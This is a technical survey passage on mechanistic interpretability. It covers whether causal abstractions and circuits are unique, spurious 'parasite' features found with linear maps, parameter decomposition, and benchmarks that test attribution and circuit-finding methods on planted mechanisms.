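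Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object runs almost any program. David Chalmers and others answered that a real implementation must also mirror the program's causal structure. The 2025 theorem implies that this requirement is not enough if the mapping can still take any form.

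One small circuit for the equality task compares the first pair, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and copies that answer to its output. It does not store the second comparison. But one can define a variable that is "yes" when the first comparison agrees with the final answer and "no" otherwise, and this variable always equals the second comparison. After this relabelling, the circuit has the same causal structure as the two-comparison algorithm, but interventions become complicated. To make the circuit behave as if the first pair were equal, one has to set the stored comparison to "yes" and also replace the rule for the final answer with one that looks only at the second pair.

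Geiger and colleagues accept this relabelling even though its interventions are unnatural. In their view, a causal explanation should let us control a system and answer questions about what would happen if something changed. A translated algorithm lets us do both. Its interventions are also modular, so we can change one variable without disturbing the others. They therefore count even a strange mapping as a minimal kind of implementation, relative to a stated class of translations.

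Geiger and colleagues deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Researchers almost always want to know what a model will do beyond a fixed set of inputs and outputs, such as on new inputs, after more training, or on a task with vague boundaries. A child who has learned the two-comparison algorithm with shapes and faces should also be able to apply it to arrows that point up or down, which requires the arrows to activate the same internal variables as the shapes and faces did. A mapping that doesn't reflect how the system works gives no reason to expect this. They conclude that the right restriction on mappings may differ between kinds of systems and tasks.

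Some evidence supports this link with prediction. In a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. One task, for example, asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version changes the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. The failure on new names in the Pythia experiments is also consistent with this link, since that alignment gave good control over familiar prompts but predicted little beyond them.

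The theorem has more practical relevance than Geiger and colleagues suggest. Reversible networks learned alignments for the two-comparison and ABAB–ABBA algorithms, including with untrained models, so the difficulty of training does not reliably prevent such alignments. Geiger and colleagues say that the required interventions were strikingly difficult to find and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them, which is true of the algorithm that copies the first input.

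### Spurious features with nearly linear maps

*Parasite Features*, which shares its first author with the 2025 theorem, argues that allowing only linear maps is not a safe way to avoid these problems. It starts from an absurd rule for English grammar, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A competent language model does not follow this rule, so no internal variable should implement it.

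However, the model may have a direction u that separates prompts by gender and another direction v that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can connect the two, and the paper calls the result a *parasite feature*. It resembles the subspace illusion, but neither direction has to be inactive or ignored in normal runs. For example, the model may use u to choose between "he" and "she", and v to make verbs agree with ordinary plural subjects.

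The earlier coordinates show what a linear map adds to a rotation. Suppose u is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. All the subjects are singular, so let v be −3 for every prompt, and let the verb become plural when v is above 0. Swapping one coordinate after a rotation can raise v by at most 1, which is not enough. Now take the linear map

φ(u, v) = (u, v − 2u)

This gives (−1, −1) for a masculine base and (1, −5) for a feminine source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, −1), which φ⁻¹ converts to u = 1 and v = −1 + 2 = 1. The verb becomes plural, as the absurd rule predicts, because the map converts a difference in gender into a shift along the model's direction for verb number and amplifies it enough to make the verb plural.

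*Parasite Features* proves that a suitable invertible linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs into two clusters, another steers the output, and the clusters are tight enough relative to the distance to the steering threshold. The two directions can be perpendicular and have unrelated meanings. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

The experiments used DAS with maps only slightly more general than rotations. After a rotation, the first two coordinates could undergo any invertible linear transformation, and the intervention swapped the first of them. In Pythia-1B, this was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out prompts. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

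The other main experiment tested a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama-3.1-8B stores whether to carry a one into the tens column when it adds two-digit numbers. The MIB benchmark had included this hypothesis, and rotations had failed to confirm it, but the richer map succeeded. For example, 18 + 11 has no carry, so successfully swapping its stored carry value into 27 + 64 changes the answer from 91 to 81.

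The study tested whether these alignments were spurious by moving random prompts to points across the two-dimensional plane and recording how the output changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform, prompts with singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively. For the other two alignments, the prompts lay in a region where the output did not change, because the feature separated them along one diagonal of the plane while the output changed along the other.

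The study also removed the plane from the model's activations on addition problems. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. So although the plane can control the tens digit, the model hardly needs it to add.

The gender rule might still meet Geiger and colleagues' minimal standard for being implemented, since the map does provide control, but it would be a poor explanation of how Pythia chooses verbs. The case also shows that success on held-out prompts of the same kind is a weaker form of generalisation than Geiger and colleagues have in mind.

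Both examples depend on the claim that the connected directions are unrelated, but *Parasite Features* does not fully formalize causal independence. Gender and verb number are grammatically independent. A carry, however, should change the tens digit, so the argument in that example depends on the geometry of the plane and on the ablation. *Parasite Features* acknowledges that other components might have compensated for the ablation, as in self-repair. Still, there is strong evidence that this plane is not where Llama normally stores any carry it uses. It is not known whether Llama represents the carry elsewhere or adds without one.

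## Whether a network has only one correct explanation

The rule that tied verb number to gender was easy to reject because it is absurd. The choice is harder when several sensible explanations of the same behaviour pass every test that researchers apply. Statisticians call this a failure of *identifiability*. A quantity is identifiable if the data, together with the stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. In this example they allow many:

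y = (α + β)x + noise

α = 1, β = 2 and α = 0, β = 3 both give y = 3x + noise

More measurements of x and y will never separate the two cases, although they will determine the sum, 3. Finding α requires a different kind of measurement or an extra assumption, such as that α and β are equal.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea of identifiability to interpretability. An explanation of a given behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the stated criteria. Having more than one such explanation is a separate problem from the instability that Méloux and two coauthors later measured by resampling prompts, because it would remain even with unlimited prompts. In this section, a circuit is faithful if it matches the network's outputs, and an algorithm is faithful if it matches the network's mechanism.

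### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list its possible explanations instead of searching for a good one. They listed them in two ways.

In the first approach, the researchers found circuits and then interpreted them. They deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections, ran what was left on its own, and kept the circuits that still got every answer right. They then read each remaining neuron as a logic gate, working forward from the inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 0.9 when both inputs are 0 and below 0.3 otherwise. If activations above 0.5 count as 1, the neuron is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. An interpretation is valid if every neuron's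 activations fit its assigned gate. The network had 85 perfectly accurate circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

The second way starts with an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and looks for neurons that could store its intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues accepted a match only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%. They tried only two candidate algorithms on this network, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways, not counting nested versions of the same match.

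Wider networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

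Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its first part has 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, and its second part has three layers of three neurons and an output. They could enumerate circuits only in the second part, where they found 3,209. Each of these combines with any working circuit from the first part to form a circuit for the full network. The whole first part is one such working circuit, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits.

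### Trivial variants

These totals depend on what counts as a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network, and many are hard to tell apart. In the first, one neuron computes NAND, which is true unless both inputs are 1, and another computes NOR, which is true only when both inputs are 0. NOR is therefore never true when NAND is false. A neuron in the next layer that reads both could be an OR gate or a copy of the NAND neuron, because the two give the same output for every pair of values it can receive. The list counts these as two interpretations. Merging gates that differ only on inputs they can never receive reduces the 24 to 6.

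The remaining six differ in where they divide the activations into 0 and 1. The activation of each first-layer neuron in this circuit falls as the number of 1s in the input rises, so it has three levels:

| Inputs | Activation | Reading with a low cut (NAND) | Reading with a high cut (NOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | High | 1 | 1 |
| One 1 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |

The second-layer neurons also have three levels. A description that allowed three values per neuron would cover all six interpretations, and it is arguably the only description of this circuit we need.

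The algorithm-first results for the same network shrink in a similar way. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted perfectly. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both", and another is "not (both or neither)". These store the same two facts, with true and false exchanged. The other two formulas form a similar pair and only add a redundant step that checks the finished answer against "A or B" again. One ambiguity remains after the merging, because either of two neurons can hold the fact that at least one input is 1.

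The huge totals therefore exaggerate the disagreement, though one circuit is not enough to tell by how much. Other counting rules understate it. To keep the search manageable across many networks, Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that retained more than about 70% of the network, and they never let a gate occupy several neurons.

Stricter tests can also rule out alternative explanations. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in the series "Which Circuit is it?", scores the circuits of a toy network by patching. Several circuits tied on sufficiency and necessity. Two further scores, which test whether the rest of the network can restore or disrupt the behaviour, narrowed these to a single set of neurons. But that set could be wired in several ways, all of which scored the same.

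It is hard to extrapolate from these toy networks to language models, which are very large but also perform many tasks. In the toy networks, the number of explanations increased with network size but decreased as the networks took on more tasks.

### Different circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 directly for rival circuits. They trained a mask, which keeps or removes each edge, to preserve performance on the task with few edges. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. They tested each circuit with every other edge set to zero, a harder test than mean or resample ablation.

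On indirect object identification, Chen and colleagues found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both predicted the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 edges, 4.1% of their union. In 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and had 11 edges in common. They conclude that a task has no privileged mechanism. They suggest this is expected when the contributions of thousands of edges add up, because many different subsets will have nearly the same total.

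Their numbers also support a more cautious reading, in which the two circuits may work separately when everything else is set to zero but are not independent routes in the intact model. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, and these two share 96, roughly twice the chance level. Twenty random circuits would almost certainly have no edge in common, but the twenty circuits here share 11, and those 11 edges alone achieve over 90% accuracy. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first circuit from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although the remaining model still contained 93% of the second circuit's edges.

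The shared edges are not strictly necessary either. Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 to three, which still gave 86.7% accuracy. When they excluded those three, the search could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, but it could when they treated prompts with the name orders ABBA and BABA as separate tasks.

Méloux and colleagues question the common proposal to prefer the sparsest explanation. They doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different candidate, and sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. In GPT-2, the sparsest circuit is the three-edge one, and it looks like a poor explanation. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to head 10.7 and then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the names they attend to. With its other inputs set to zero, the head cannot attend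 selectively, so it presumably spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. John occurs twice and Mary once, so John's logit would fall about twice as far, leaving Mary ahead. If this is right, the sparsest circuit solves the task by counting names, using a head that lowers the right answer's logit in the full model.

Defining the behaviour more strictly is a more sensible way to narrow the choice of circuits. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits trained only to choose the right name with circuits trained to match GPT-2's whole output distribution. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% among those trained only on the name and 34% among those trained on the whole distribution. Many of the alternatives had therefore matched GPT-2 on the name but not on the rest of its prediction.

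### Neuron groups and confident answers

Researchers often show that a group of neurons matters by changing its activations and observing a different answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asks how much of the group this result depends on. The prompts are two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", for which the model has to identify Simba and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

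Intervening on a selected group of 12 neurons made the models prefer Simba to Scar in a question about The Lion King. Across Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, such interventions changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, whereas interventions on random groups of 12 neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group and found that the full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in the Qwen model and seven or eight in the others.

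In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such alternatives were common when the model was unsure and rarer when it was confident, as measured by the margin between the two answers' logits:

| Margin before the intervention | Cases | Cases with non-overlapping alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 or more | 13 | 4 |

Simple arithmetic may explain much of why confident answers appear to have more unique mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons change the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 6.5, the change takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven out of 12 must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases. Their measured effects were close to additive, which fits this explanation.

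Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data and so treats the finding as exploratory. The confident and unsure cases also involved different questions. The models are small, and the alternatives lie within groups that Yavuz had already selected for their effects. Yavuz found several ways to change an answer, but this does not show that the model has several ways of producing it.

### Whether uniqueness matters

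People who want an explanation in order to understand a network usually expect only one to be correct. Méloux and colleagues trace this expectation partly to psychology, since incompatible explanations leave a question feeling unresolved, and they also find it in the habit of writing about "the circuit" for a task. Some philosophical accounts also encourage it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Their view allows a network to contain several compatible explanations at different levels of detail, but it seems to imply that two explanations cannot both be right if they attribute different steps to the same neurons.

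A pragmatic view is that an explanation is adequate if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues defended their method partly on this ground in the dispute over the subspace illusion. On this view, choosing between explanations that make the same predictions is a matter of convenience. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics without asking which is true.

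The weakness of this view is that researchers can compare predictions only on the inputs they have tried. The post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes an algorithm that counts as a valid abstraction on one set of inputs but mispredicts the output for a new input. One reader replied that causal models always depend on assumptions about the inputs. That may be so, but an auditor looking for a hidden trigger is interested in the inputs that those assumptions leave out. Researchers can avoid this problem with XOR by testing all four inputs, but a language model has too many inputs to test.

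Most users probably don't need an explanation to be fully unique. In the statistical example, the data cannot determine α, but someone who only wants to predict y from x needs only the sum. Similarly, an auditor could collect the explanations that pass the available tests and check whether they agree on the question being audited. If one is consistent with a trigger and another rules it out, neither can support a claim that the model is safe.

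### When two explanations are the same

A third response is that many apparent rivals are the same explanation in different forms. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues more generally that to obtain a unique estimate, researchers must first say which alternatives their measurements cannot distinguish and treat those as a single class. Values of α and β with the same sum form one such class, and the two XOR formulas that exchange true and false form another.

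In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two algorithmic interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To allow for approximate equivalence, they measure how far an implementation of one interpretation can be from the nearest implementation of the other.

Nobody can list every implementation, so their test uses samples. It makes variants of each model by altering components outside the relevant circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then compares the variants' internal representations by how well a linear map turns one into the other. Let p₁ be the share of trials in which two variants of the first model are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to the second model, and let p₂ be the same share with the roles reversed. The score is

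congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the two models share an interpretation, a model's own variants should be closer only about half the time, so p₁ and p₂ are ½ and the score is 1. If its own variants are always closer, p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva checked the score on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers from each. Pairs of networks made from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between networks made from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

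One study compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier research had found that each family uses a consistent circuit but that the circuits differ between families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier research, but models in one family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their representations similar whatever algorithm they use. Researchers must also choose a circuit before running the test, and if a task has several circuits, their choice determines which components count as outside the circuit.

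The theory has a related limit. Sun and Toneva prove that

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between representations + error terms

where κ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. If an interpretation is so vague that very different networks implement it, κ is large and similar representations guarantee little. The extreme case is an interpretation that specifies only the outputs and may be aligned in any way at all, which every network with those outputs implements. A useful notion of equivalence therefore still depends on a prior decision about the level of detail and the permitted alignments.

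### Stating the assumptions

If tests alone cannot single out an explanation, researchers can still state the assumptions they used to choose one. Lin and Liu (2026) call for this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, following economists, who are expected to state the conditions under which their data support a causal conclusion. They recommend that a paper making a causal claim say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list its assumptions in a numbered section. The paper should also give a test or a possible refutation for each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

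For activation patching, the assumptions include that the circuit contains all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest. A large patching effect does not establish any of these. Lin and Liu say that anyone who assumes it does is confusing validation with identification.

Lin and Liu support their case with an audit of ten papers, none of which had a section on identification assumptions. Five treated a validation measure, such as faithfulness or alignment accuracy, as support for a causal claim without discussing the assumptions separately, and three more did so in part. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but this result adds very little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and would have missed a section in the body of a paper. The number of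 papers in that audit that substituted validation for identification was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

Lin and Liu deliberately selected the ten papers and make no claim about how common the problem is. Their leading example is also somewhat unfair. They say the study of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit did not state that the circuit exhausts all the causal pathways. But Wang and colleagues, who ran that study, tested the circuit for completeness and reported where it failed, which is close to what Lin and Liu ask for, even without the heading.

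The proposal still seems sensible, because it takes little effort and lets readers see what to challenge. Lin and Liu recognise that such sections could become boilerplate. Stating an assumption that nobody can check also would not help anyone choose between explanations, though readers would at least know about the assumption.

### Training sparse models

Researchers can train a network that has fewer possible explanations than an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a computation cannot easily be spread across many neurons.

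Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they mean-ablated everything outside a candidate circuit and searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a target performance. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Deleting a circuit from the full model severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

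Some circuits are small enough to read completely. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks and another records which kind they are. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If this description is right, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than one bracket among 10. The model does make this mistake. Dense models of similar ability make it too, although this does not prove that they use the same circuit. A successful prediction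 about unfamiliar inputs is better evidence for an explanation than another good ablation score.

A small circuit has fewer possible alternatives of the same size, but it need not be unique. Gao and colleagues merged some components of the bracket circuit by hand because they appeared redundant, so sparse training had not removed all duplication. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an interpretation based on one task may not hold for another.

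Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, unlikely ever to match the best models, and hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They also report preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate between their activations. This approach would help explain existing models, but it again raises the question of whether a replacement model uses the same mechanism as the original.

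### Decomposing the weights

*Parameter decomposition* works on an existing network and divides its weights, rather than its activations, into parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version in which the parts must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper and recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately. A weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction v and writes one direction u:

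W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Different sets of parts can add up to the same weight matrix. For example, a layer that copies two numbers unchanged can be decomposed in more than one way. One decomposition has a part for each number. Another has a part that copies their average to both places and a part that copies half their difference, with opposite signs. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first decomposition needs one part per input and the second needs two, so a criterion that favors fewer parts selects the first. If the inputs point in all directions equally often, both decompositions nearly always need both parts, and the criterion does not favor either one. Whether the parts are identifiable therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

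Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add a stricter test: it must be possible to remove the parts that an input does not need in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. Suppose someone writes a weight of 2 as 2 + 5 − 5 and calls the last two parts unnecessary. Removing both does no harm, but removing only one leaves −3 or 7. To catch such cases, the training procedure searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. The earlier version tried combinations at random and could miss the most damaging one.

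Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Compared with transcoders, it gave a better balance between using few parts and reproducing the model's output, and its parts were about as interpretable. It was also less prone to *feature splitting*, in which a larger decomposition breaks one feature into several narrower ones. Feature splitting matters for uniqueness because it makes the list of features depend on a size that the researchers choose. The researchers also edited by hand the weights behind the model's predictions about emotions, and the effects were predictable. The model is tiny by current standards, and they note that calling the parts its true mechanisms would require accepting that such mechanisms exist in real networks.

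Two redundant parts tie even under the stricter test. In the capped sum min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1, keeping either *a* or *b* preserves the output whatever happens to the other. Both choices use one part, so the criteria rank them equally, although the network adds both *a* and *b*.

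## Comparing the methods on planted mechanisms and on vision transformers

When several explanations of a trained network pass every available test, nobody can tell which is right. In a *known-answer test*, researchers avoid this problem by building or training a network so that they know what it relies on. They then run an interpretability method without using that knowledge and measure how much of the answer it recovers. For a saliency map, the answer is a region of the image, and faithfulness means causal relevance. For a circuit, the answer is a set of components or edges. Nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary vision transformers, so for these models a faithful circuit is again one whose outputs match the network's.

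If F is the set of parts that a method selects and T is the true set, then

precision = |F ∩ T| ÷ |F|

recall = |F ∩ T| ÷ |T|

Suppose the true circuit has 10 edges and a search returns 12, of which 8 are correct. Precision is 67% and recall is 80%. Recall alone would be a poor measure, because a method that selected the whole network would score 100%.

### Cues planted in photographs

It is hard to ensure that a network depends on a planted feature. In 2020, Adebayo and others gave pictures of dogs and birds different backgrounds and took the background to be the correct explanation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a network trained on those pictures could also classify them by the animal alone. They raised a similar objection to the dataset in Yang's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*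 (2019), because a network that classifies backgrounds can ignore the object in front, even when that object also predicts the label.

Zhou and colleagues solved this by making the original photographs useless for predicting the labels. They took photographs of pairs of easily confused bird species and assigned each one of two labels at random. They then altered part of every photograph that got the first label, using a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. A network that ignores the alteration would be right only half the time on average, so one that scores over 95% must be using it.

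About 70 of their 100 networks reached that accuracy. For these, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of attribution inside the altered region R, where s_i is the score of pixel i:

attribution share = Σ_{i in R} |s_i| ÷ Σ_i |s_i|

R must include every place where an alteration could have appeared, because a network can also use the absence of an alteration. If images with one label have a watermark at the top and images with the other label have it at the bottom, an empty top edge is good evidence for the second label.

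The share should have been close to 100%. When the region covered 40% of the image, the best of the five methods, SHAP, gave it 69% on average, while random scores would have given it 40%. The results also depended strongly on the kind of alteration, and the maps usually marked a watermark better than the place where one was missing. For most combinations of method and alteration, the share hardly rose as a network became more accurate during training, although the network must have been relying increasingly on the alteration.

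A target of 100% may be too strict for some of the alterations. To tell whether a patch is unusually bright, a network may need to compare it with the rest of the photograph, so the surrounding pixels would affect the output too. This reasoning applies less well to a watermark.

Random labels also make the network unusually simple, because it has only one thing to learn. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with labels that kept their original value with probability r, so that the birds became informative again. For a nearly perfect classifier, the theory behind SHAP implies that the planted region should get at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or 70% when r is 0.8. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as they should, but even SHAP showed no such trend for the other alterations.

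Zhou and colleagues applied the same approach to text by changing every article in a set of beer reviews to "the" for one random label and "a" for the other. The network, an older recurrent design with an attention mechanism, classified over 97% of the reviews correctly. It gave the articles 8.6% of its attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words, so its attention weights would not have revealed that it relied only on them. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real investigation, researchers train a network that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it.

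### Cues that the user does not know about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would reveal a spurious cue to someone who, unlike the researchers in those experiments, did not know where to look. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and identify dog breeds. In the training data, one class carried a cue unrelated to the task: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

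To verify the networks' reliance on the cue without using any explanation, they added the cue to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the network switched to the cue's class. A network counted as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. They then compared saliency maps by structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The table shows the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays.

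| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound networks on untagged images (low is good) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone (low is good) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

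The first row suggests that the maps mark the tag when a network relies on it, but the third row shows that they also tend to mark it when the network ignores it. On the dog photographs, the sound network's gradient maps matched the tag-only map better than the faulty network's did (0.76 against 0.71). Guided backpropagation looks best in the first row and worst in the other two. This fits the earlier finding that it partly reconstructs the input image, since a reconstruction will include a conspicuous tag whether or not the network uses it.

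These similarity scores are a rough measure. The tag-only map is blank almost everywhere, so any mostly blank map may resemble it. Values below 0.4 in the second row mean that the faulty and sound networks had visibly different maps, but this difference may not help a user detect the fault, because two sound networks might differ just as much and a user normally has only one network to look at. With the blurred background, all the methods struggled even when the researchers knew about the cue.

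A study with 200 participants avoids the problems of the similarity measure. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For the faulty classifier, those who saw only its predictions gave a median of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. The maps therefore made people somewhat more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and was using TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user supplies and so cannot test a concept that nobody has thought of.

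Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue but cannot be relied on to reveal a cue that no one suspects. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some of them may be effective.

### Transformers with known circuits

For circuits, researchers have to control the network's weights as well as its data. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits, many of them based on programs compiled by Tracr. The benchmark trains its networks because compiled weights look nothing like trained ones. One procedure, interchange intervention training, rewards a network when swapping its internal values has the effects that an algorithm predicts. Components outside the intended circuit can still affect the network's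 output, so the circuit may not fully explain its behavior. *InterpBench* uses a stricter version that also trains those components to have no effect. It reports that networks trained with the stricter version correctly implement the Tracr circuits, while those trained with the original do not.

On these networks, ACDC identified the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over nodes or edges. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant, which is encouraging because EAP-IG, a gradient method, needs less compute.

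*InterpBench* is closer to a best-case test than a worst-case one, since its networks are very small and each has a single circuit. The paper calls it a worst-case analysis because a method that fails here will not give faithful results on advanced language models. That inference is mostly reasonable, but a method can also appear to fail because the reference circuit is wrong, as with ACDC on a Tracr program.

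Success is weaker evidence, because the strict training removes conditions that cause trouble in ordinary models, such as backup components and rival circuits. A search that always misses one of two redundant parts, as in the capped sum, could therefore score perfectly here. The planted cues in photographs have a similar limitation, because a real classifier can combine many weak cues, in which case no single region is the right answer.

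Methods can also be tested on ordinary language models, where the correct circuit is unknown, as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) does with its CPR and CMD scores. Leading on these scores shows only that a method's circuits match the model's outputs well. Ranking alignment maps by intervention accuracy has a similar weakness, because it would favour the map that located Llama's carry in activations the model hardly needed.

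### Taking the object out of the picture

Researchers can apply both generations of method to vision transformers, because these models classify photographs but have the attention heads, MLP layers and residual stream of a language model. They cut an image into square patches and treat each patch like a token. To look for circuits by activation patching, researchers need a corrupted version of each image.

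Swapping one name in a sentence about Mary and John changes one token but keeps the length and grammar the same, and the new sentence has a definite right answer. A zebra in a photograph covers many patches, and no single replacement turns it into something else. Blanking out the patches would create an image unlike any in the training data, which is the problem that remove-and-retrain was meant to solve for saliency maps.

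Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use a dataset in which one program has found the outline of the object and another has filled the hole with plausible background, a step called *inpainting*. Their method, Vi-CD, then searches for edges much as ACDC does. If x is the original image, x̃ the inpainted one and r_u the output of component u, the input to component v is

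Σ_u [k_uv r_u(x) + (1 − k_uv) r_u(x̃)]

where k_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v is still in the circuit and 0 otherwise. The search judges each removal by the score of the correct class instead of KL divergence. To save time, all the attention heads in a layer share one set of incoming edges.

Żukowska and colleagues searched for a circuit for each class, using 128 correctly classified images, and scored each circuit by how many images of that class it still classified correctly. In a standard ImageNet transformer, Vi-CD's circuits were almost perfectly accurate with less than 10% of the edges. They were about a tenth the size of EAP-IG circuits of similar accuracy, while plain EAP did little better than removing edges at random.

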